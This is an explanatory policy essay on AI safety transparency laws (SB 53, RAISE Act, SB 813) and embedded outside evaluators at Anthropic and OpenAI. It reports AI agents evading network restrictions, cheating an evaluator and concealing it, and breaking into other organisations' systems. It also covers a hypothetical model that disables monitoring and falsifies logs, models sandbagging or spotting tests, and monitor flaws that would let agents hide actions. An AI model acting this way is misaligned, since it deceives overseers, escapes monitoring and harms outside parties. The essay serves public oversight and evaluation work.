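Under California's SB 53, companies may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted originals for five years. Researchers studying public algorithm registers wanted a similar rule for fields left empty. However, SB 53 does not require the state to compare the published versions with the originals.

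SB 53's special whistleblower protection also covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 does not protect someone who takes a safety document to a newspaper, whereas EU law does in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that negotiators dropped whistleblower protections and outside audits from New York's law.

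### How an incident report loses its detail

Suppose a company uses one of its models to write software, and the model disables a monitoring tool and makes a false entry to hide what it did. Under SB 53, information about the incident would pass through four stages:

| Stage | Who can read it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Company files | Company staff | Logs, the model's output, staff messages and any earlier warnings |
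| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether it involved internal use |
| Forwarded report | Legislature, governor, federal government or state agencies | The same report, if officials choose to send it |
| Yearly summary | Legislature and governor | Anonymised and combined information about all the incidents reviewed |

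The first and largest loss comes when the company decides whether it has anything to report. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

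A real case suggests that this definition could leave out a lot. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests between May and July 2026. The agents also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

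If nobody was hurt, only the fourth category is likely to apply. OpenAI could argue that the test invited the agents to hack, and a regulator could answer that it did not invite them to deceive. They could also disagree about whether the agents' behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe. The EU code is more likely to cover such a case because it treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

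It can also be unclear when the deadline starts. California gives a company 15 days from when it discovers the incident. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so either month could arguably count as the discovery. New York's 72 hours start as soon as the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. This makes it harder to postpone the deadline by prolonging an investigation, but the 72 hours might not have started in May if the engineers really did not understand what they were seeing.

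A quick report is also likely to be incomplete. Companies in California may send a corrected version when they learn more, but they do not have to, so the regulator could be left with only the first account. Companies that have signed the EU code must provide updates and a final report.

Once the state has the report, the public cannot get it through a records request, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. According to the New York State Senate's text of the law, New York has a similar exemption, which also covers reports that its regulator passes to other agencies.

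California's first yearly summary is due from 1 January 2027. New York's follows a year later and may also include anything else the regulator considers relevant to safety, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

Keeping the reports anonymous will be difficult because the laws cover so few large companies. If California receives two reports in a year, almost any useful detail could reveal which companies sent them, so officials may publish little more than the count. Readers could not tell whether a low count meant safe models, poor detection or a narrow reading of the definition.

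### Enforcement so far

There has been very little enforcement to judge these laws by. Enforcement of New York's law has not started. Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and none seem to have been made public, although safety staff can sue an employer that retaliates against them for a protected report. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026.

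New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and has opened a website where large developers must register. The office will review their safety frameworks with a new research centre at Binghamton University, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These arrangements could avoid New York City's problem with its hiring law, which it assigned to a department without the necessary expertise.

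The American fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million fine is 0.002 per cent of that revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be $1.5 billion. The American fines alone would hardly affect such a company's decisions, though a lawsuit could still hurt its reputation or force it to explain its conduct in court.

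### What publication can achieve

Outsiders can find errors that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who studied the biological-risk tests that OpenAI published for its o1-preview model. The analyst could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either. Publishing the tests exposed a weakness in them, though it did not establish whether the model was dangerous.

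Companies can also learn from one another's failures. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own model evaluations after OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done. Anthropic found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A confidential report to a state office might not have led to that search unless officials had seen the wider danger and warned other developers.

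Publication also lets outsiders compare what a company promised in its framework with what it reports about a new model. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

But this gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to "appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than one that names a test and a passing score. A company may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which at least lets critics object. Neither American law lets them sue over a violation, however, so a reader who catches a company breaking its promise has to embarrass the company or persuade the Attorney General to act.

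### Reasons to keep some records closed

California's legislature said it closed incident reports to the public because publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. A report on how a user got a model to explain virus production could serve as instructions, and one on an unrepaired flaw in a company's defences could help the next attacker.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy, because keeping them protects the company's income and may leave the public worse off. But commercial and security concerns overlap, since a training method that is valuable to a competitor could also be dangerous if misused. A commenter on Transformer's article worried about sensitive information reaching rival developers or hostile states.

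These arguments apply mainly to technical details. They do little to justify hiding when a company learned of a problem, whether it followed its own rules, or who approved the release of a model despite a warning. The opinions of the US surveillance court show that a government can often publish a court's reasoning while blacking out the surveillance techniques it discusses.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a similar division for important decisions about AI. A supervisor would read the full record, whose contents could be kept secret from the public. The public would always learn that the record existed, and would also learn who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened afterwards. Under SB 53, by contrast, the public may not learn that a particular incident report exists.

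Their proposal would also hide the names of staff who objected, so that junior employees could speak up safely. It would be easier to defend than California's blanket exemption, though they recognise that a record is not enough unless someone can use it to correct the problem or impose a penalty.

### A regulator that knows every company's weaknesses

An office that collects the full safety records of every leading developer could compare their defences and see which dangerous abilities were emerging at several companies at once. No single company has that knowledge, which is one of the best arguments for having such an office. But the knowledge would also make the office a valuable target for spies, and its staff could misuse it or take it to a future employer.

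California's legislature anticipated some of this risk. The Office of Emergency Services must protect reports about internal use from unauthorised access and limit them to staff with a specific need to see them. It receives short reports and summaries, so it holds much less than the full record. The companies still know far more about their own models than anyone else does. The EU's AI Office receives more of the record, but the AI Act requires it to keep that information confidential.

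Governments may also want this information for their own purposes. They buy AI systems and sometimes depend on the companies they regulate, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out. California can forward incident reports to the federal government, and a report about an unusually effective hacking model could interest an intelligence agency as well as a safety official. SB 53 requires officials to consider national security before forwarding a report, but it doesn't restrict how the recipient uses the report.

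The risk seems worth taking for now, because without the regulator only the companies would have this knowledge. The case would be stronger if the office had to log who opened each report and an outside auditor could inspect that log.

### How record-keeping changes a company

Disclosure laws also affect what a company writes down in the first place. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, use that term for the ways in which organisations change when they have to keep records for accountability. They build on work from 1993 by the scholar Philip Agre, who described how employers reorganise work so that computers can track it. Agre divided the process into five phases, and they could apply to incident reporting like this:

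1. **Analysis:** The company decides what counts as an incident.
2. **Articulation:** It sets out the steps from a first warning to a final decision, in a form that software can track.
3. **Imposition:** It requires engineers to follow those steps.
4. **Instrumentation:** It adds forms and automatic logging, and the engineers start to adapt their work to them.
5. **Elaboration:** Managers, lawyers and auditors analyse the records, combine them with others and adjust the categories.

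Lawmakers want some of these changes. A company that hasn't defined an incident is unlikely to notice a pattern of incidents. But an event that fits no category may go unrecorded, and staff may change what they write because they know who could read it. An engineer who once typed "this looks dangerous" in a group chat might phone a colleague instead. Police officers did something similar when they entered "investigation" as the reason for a licence plate search.

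Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that record-keeping was widespread, that internal and external demands could conflict, and that some employees resisted the practices imposed on them. This supports the idea that people respond to record-keeping, but it doesn't show how often safety staff at AI companies leave things out of their records, or whether SB 53 has made them do so.

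The researchers also warn that accountability records can become a form of surveillance. In their example, an employer monitors office attendance by tracking when staff tap their entry cards. To show that the monitoring is fair, the employer might record the measures and thresholds it uses and analyse more data about its staff. But the same records might help employees find out how the system judges them and challenge it. At an AI company, the detailed logs needed to investigate a dangerous model could likewise contain users' conversations and employees' messages.

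The EU requires automatic logs for many high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring. These logs could mostly expose the company or the people it monitors, depending on what they record and who may read them.

### Many inspectors or deep inspection

Arms control has a longer history of deciding who may inspect sensitive facilities. Among 128 arms control agreements, those between two parties tended to allow deeper inspection and impose heavier duties, while those with many members gave members more chances to consult one another but weaker rights to inspect.

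One likely reason is that each extra inspector is another person who could leak secrets. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other's missile bases, and each stationed inspectors outside a factory in the other's country. Neither would likely have offered the same access to every government.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception to this pattern. Almost every country is a member, and the treaty provides for regular inspections of declared sites. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. A treaty can therefore combine broad membership with deep access on paper, though using its strongest powers may be politically difficult.

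Counting treaty provisions also cannot show who bears the burden of inspection. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections but exempts the arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers. Across the agreements, inspection rights and reporting duties tended to grow together, while the right to challenge an inspector's findings lagged behind.

The AI laws follow a similar pattern to the treaties. Anyone can read a company's framework, a regulator can read somewhat more, and only the company can see everything. But the law can force companies, unlike states, to accept inspection, so legislators have more freedom to combine broad public access with detailed inspection. They could let a few auditors examine the full records and require those auditors to publish whether the company had kept its promises.

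### Voluntary auditors and a federal bill

California has started to regulate such auditors but does not require AI developers to hire them. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that the governor signed two laws in September 2026. Despite the headline, the first law, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly lets developers operate without an audit. By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for recognising "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risks.

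A developer may pay such an organisation, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each year the organisation must send the state a summary of its methods and of any funding changes relevant to its independence, but the law does not require it to publish its findings about a model. If someone later sues over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard can count as evidence but does not settle the case. This may encourage careful companies to buy audits, but a company with something to hide does not have to buy one.

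The second law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not check whether AI systems comply with state law. Members of the public will be able to report misconduct by an auditor, which gives them some oversight of the auditors, but the audit report goes to the company. According to the successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), legislators dropped a rule that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law prohibits them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit.

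An Illinois law that takes effect at the start of 2027 goes further by requiring independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit to independent review, publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and report incidents, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with others in July 2026. An earlier discussion draft would have given licensed auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft also set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

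The bill has not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November, but that by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without him. In January, Democrats take control of the House committee responsible for the bill. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins, so Trahan would have to introduce it again.

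The rewrite could determine whether the state laws remain in force. Trahan's office had said the federal package would take over the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

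## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, while Congress was still debating outside reviews, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have access to its internal models, records or staff. No law required this at the time, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Like the secret US surveillance court, this is a form of delegated inspection. But AI companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what they may see, whereas the intelligence agencies cannot pick the court's judges.

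### How companies watch their own models

AI companies use agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and help with research. The companies look for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intended, mainly by testing models in invented situations and by running software that monitors agents as they work and flags anything suspicious.

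Anthropic admits that both methods have weaknesses. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes the company's August 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic said that models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. The company thinks this may happen more often than its researchers can detect. A model might also "sandbag", or do badly on purpose, so that the company monitors it less. Bentham's prisoners were supposed to be restrained by not knowing when they were being watched, but a model that can tell a test from ordinary work does not face that uncertainty.

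Outsiders have found gaps in the monitoring software too. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, sent a staff member to spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. METR's *Updates* says the exercise, published in March 2026, found several new vulnerabilities.

METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, then each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions and act with all their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected safeguards in use, but the researchers had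 not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the exercise, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers had no right to reveal whether it had. Readers of the summary could therefore learn that the monitoring had serious gaps, but not whether the summary left out worse ones.

### Why the companies let evaluators in

OpenAI had supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, but evaluators often had to hurry. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four. A voluntary standard for evaluators says such work often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies can almost dictate terms because they have all the bargaining power.

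Tests before release also reveal little about what agents do inside a company. That became a public concern after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026, including when OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

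Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This one-page document includes a commitment to independent evaluation but does not explain how to carry it out. Trump called it "morally binding".

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its examiners, an AI company can decline to renew its agreement with an evaluator.

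### The dispute over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The sources said the companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, but one said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

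Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

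Neither reply fully contradicts the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve some reports. OpenAI's account of its standard practice does not match the terms of the summer's monitoring exercise, under which the researchers could not disclose redactions.

The two sides disagree partly because a fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Details of a company's new training method, for example, could help the public judge how soon the company might build an AI it cannot control.

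Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

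Anthropic announced METR's terms the next day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's access as the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators such as SecureBio carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. METR has similar publication rights and much the same access as an employee.

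OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The most detailed terms are for Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Much the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data and models needed to test four agreed claims |
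| **Talking to staff** | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Only employees whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest names |
| **Redaction** | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions |
| **Right to comment on redactions** | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

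OpenAI has agreed not to redact information merely because it is unfavourable. It may still withhold information from Apollo for security reasons, to protect intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An unfavourable document will often also contain something confidential, so outsiders would struggle to tell why OpenAI withheld it.

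OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says the company may also ask assessors to delay publication. Reuters mentions no such provision in its account of METR's terms at Anthropic. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if a company releases the model in the meantime.

The rules on interviews may be the most restrictive part of Apollo's agreement. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee who wants to warn Apollo about a manager would have to accept that OpenAI will learn of the contact.

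Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours but lets the company block a true statement by declining to confirm it, though Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined.

The other three agreements are narrower or less clear. thezvi, a blog that quotes the announcements at length, gives these details:

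- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
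- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. It will publish some of what it learns.

Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors will be able to read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show whether engineers had raised a problem before managers dismissed it. The blog also points out that none of the four projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

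This is less access than Altman promised. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Its head of frontier assurance, Lama Ahmad, says assessors will see some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

A narrow assignment can produce a clear result, which a general review of a company's safety culture rarely would. One of the claims Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and if Apollo finds a single attempt, the claim is false. But OpenAI helped choose the claims, so a good result would not be evidence about the questions the company left out.

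California had just sued OpenAI when the company offered this access, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Unlike a court, which can order a company to produce documents and can impose penalties, an assessor can only report what it found and what it could not see.

### Who pays the evaluators

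METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees for its work, apart from free access to their models. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of about $71 million, so it could probably afford to stop working with any one company. But METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close friends or relatives at AI companies.

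Other evaluators have commercial ties. Anthropic chose Accenture's AI business, Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture also works with Anthropic to get companies to adopt Anthropic's products. According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason not to embarrass that company.

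### Six days of access and three dismissals

An earlier review at OpenAI illustrates the effect of limited access. After the Hugging Face incident in July, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to examine what its agents had done. They planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the earlier data. If they had left after two days as planned, they would have written their report from an incomplete record.

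The researchers could not read everything, even in six days, and wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered much worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, said that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. AI agents can get through records too long for people to read, such as San Jose's licence plate logs, but someone then has to check the agents' work.

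OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they admitted that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they wrote and redacted the report. Even without a veto, a company can influence a report if the researchers want other companies to invite them in.

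Some weeks before it announced the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the July review. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, covers the dismissals. The stated reason was reportedly that the researchers had shared information improperly while working with outsiders on safety. Two of them link their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, but OpenAI denies that this was the reason.

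Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing what the researchers shared and what their agreements with OpenAI allowed. Companies are entitled to punish employees who leak secrets. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking frankly to evaluators, because they may not know which disclosures count as misconduct. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both the staff and the company.

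All three researchers have criticised the November terms. Mikita Balesni described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during Balesni's last week at OpenAI. Balesni asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. The three researchers may well resent OpenAI after losing their jobs there, but they also know better than most outsiders what its files contain and how easily it could hide something from a visitor.

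### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what an evaluator can tell the public after seeing evidence that the public has not. Anthropic's 186-page August risk report covers the dangers of misaligned models, the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR published its review of the section on misaligned models on 20 October.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* agreed with this as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. Limited ability stops being a protection once models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might keep working.

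METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accurately summarizes the review as questioning the method while affirming that the risk is low. That affirmation offers little reassurance, because a method that might miss a high risk provides poor evidence that the risk is low.

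Anthropic withheld some examples from the public version of its report. METR, which had seen them, told readers that the examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know to trust the monitoring less, though not how much less. That is more useful than a redaction alone, which does not show whether the hidden text is good or bad news.

Reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. In May, METR (2026) published its assessment of the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines the two had discussed.

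### METR's November assessment of research speed

On 5 November METR published a much more detailed study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because if AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help even more, dangerous abilities could emerge before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic had arranged the study before its promise about embedded evaluators, but the study raised the same problems of access and redaction.

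METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw results for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and the company's forecasts, and they interviewed employees. They reached three main conclusions:

1. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.
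2. AI was probably responsible for most of the current speed-up.
3. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this.

The first conclusion rests mainly on an index that combines scores on many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work.

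According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but considers this figure very uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. In informal polls, employees gave a much higher estimate of AI's help, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

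Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the report, includes METR's explanation. METR provided a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said it had described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. It also said the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

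Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was causing the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was studying. His argument is stronger than most appeals to trade secrecy, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its lead over competitors.

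### What a reader can check

Some of METR's conclusions rest on evidence that anyone can examine, and others hardly do at all.

| METR's conclusion | What readers can examine | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The risk from misaligned models was low in July | Anthropic's published argument and METR's criticisms of it | The examples that made monitoring look weaker |
| Progress has roughly doubled | Scores of released models and METR's calculation | Scores of models that only Anthropic can run |
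| AI caused most of the speed-up | METR's summary of polls and interviews | Most of the internal evidence about causes |
| No major obstacle is in sight | METR's warning that its view changed several times | Anthropic's redacted data on possible obstacles |

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once the unreleased internal models are included, so an outsider could have analyzed the public data correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion.

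METR's judgment deserves some weight. Its team had not expected a large acceleration, so it does not seem to have gone looking for one. It also published a wide uncertainty range and explained how its estimate could be too high or too low. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, although his agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown, but the company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors might welcome the news that its research had doubled in speed.

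None of this lets a reader detect an honest mistake. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit it together. A second team, preferably one that Anthropic had not chosen, could examine the same evidence and say publicly whether it agreed. The details would stay secret, but the public would no longer depend on one team's interpretation.

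METR's work did give people a basis for holding Anthropic to account. The company's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and METR's Ajeya Cotra said publicly that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it. In a separate review published the same day as the study, METR said the August risk report had understated the acceleration. Five days later, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny played a part, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis and might have reached the same conclusion without METR.

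### A few evaluators with several companies' secrets

Embedded evaluation also concentrates sensitive knowledge in outside organizations. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Like a regulator with every developer's safety records, METR might spot a danger that each company had dismissed as a quirk of its own systems, but it would also be a target for spies.

METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, someone stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public computer systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. The incidents were minor, but a nonprofit that holds the secrets of several very rich companies will need much better security than most organisations of its size.

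Companies and evaluators have adopted or discussed several safeguards, and most of them make the inspection weaker in some way.

| Safeguard | Status | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators use company devices that stay on the premises | Used in OpenAI's monitoring exercise | The company may be able to see what they examine |
| Company staff accompany or observe evaluators | Used in the same exercise and discussed for embedded teams | Employees may not speak freely |
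| Evaluators may not be embedded at two companies at once | Under discussion | Fewer people can compare companies |
| METR's team at Anthropic keeps its work from other METR staff | In use | Colleagues cannot check the team's reasoning |
| Anthropic withholds details of model architecture | In use, with exceptions | Evaluators may miss a risk that depends on the design |

Keeping METR's team separate from its colleagues seems the most reasonable of these measures. It limits the damage that one careless or dishonest person could do, and METR can still publish its conclusions. Constant observation by company staff seems the least reasonable, because it would defeat the purpose of private interviews. A system could instead log which files the evaluators open, but someone other than the company would have to keep the log, because it would show the company what the evaluators suspected.

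Stopping people from working at two companies at once would be difficult in such a small field. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and AI, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might leave nobody able to do the work.

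Governments could also benefit from this knowledge. METR gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office and works with the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Nothing suggests that METR has passed on confidential material, and it has published a policy on how it protects it. But officials who cannot obtain a company's full safety records under disclosure laws might be tempted to ask the evaluators who have read them.

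The agreements mostly make evaluators answerable to the companies. An evaluator that leaks a training method would probably lose its access and might be sued. There is no comparable penalty for overlooking or understating a serious danger, and the public may never learn of the mistake because the evidence is confidential.

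## The court order to hand over ChatGPT conversations

METR's evaluators at Anthropic can see much of what employees see, but not customer data. In a New York copyright case, however, judges have ordered OpenAI to give millions of its customers' conversations to the newspapers suing it. The newspapers wanted to examine OpenAI's conduct, but much of the evidence was in the chats of people uninvolved in the dispute.

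The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they used millions of news articles to build products that now compete with newspapers (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI's main defence is "fair use", a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The court is handling the case together with similar claims from other newspapers and many authors. District Judge Sidney Stein oversees the case, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang decides most disputes about evidence.

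| Date | Judge | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Wang | OpenAI must keep all chats it would otherwise delete |
| 9 October 2025 | Wang | That duty ended on 26 September, by agreement |
| 7 November 2025 | Wang | OpenAI must hand over 20 million de-identified chats |
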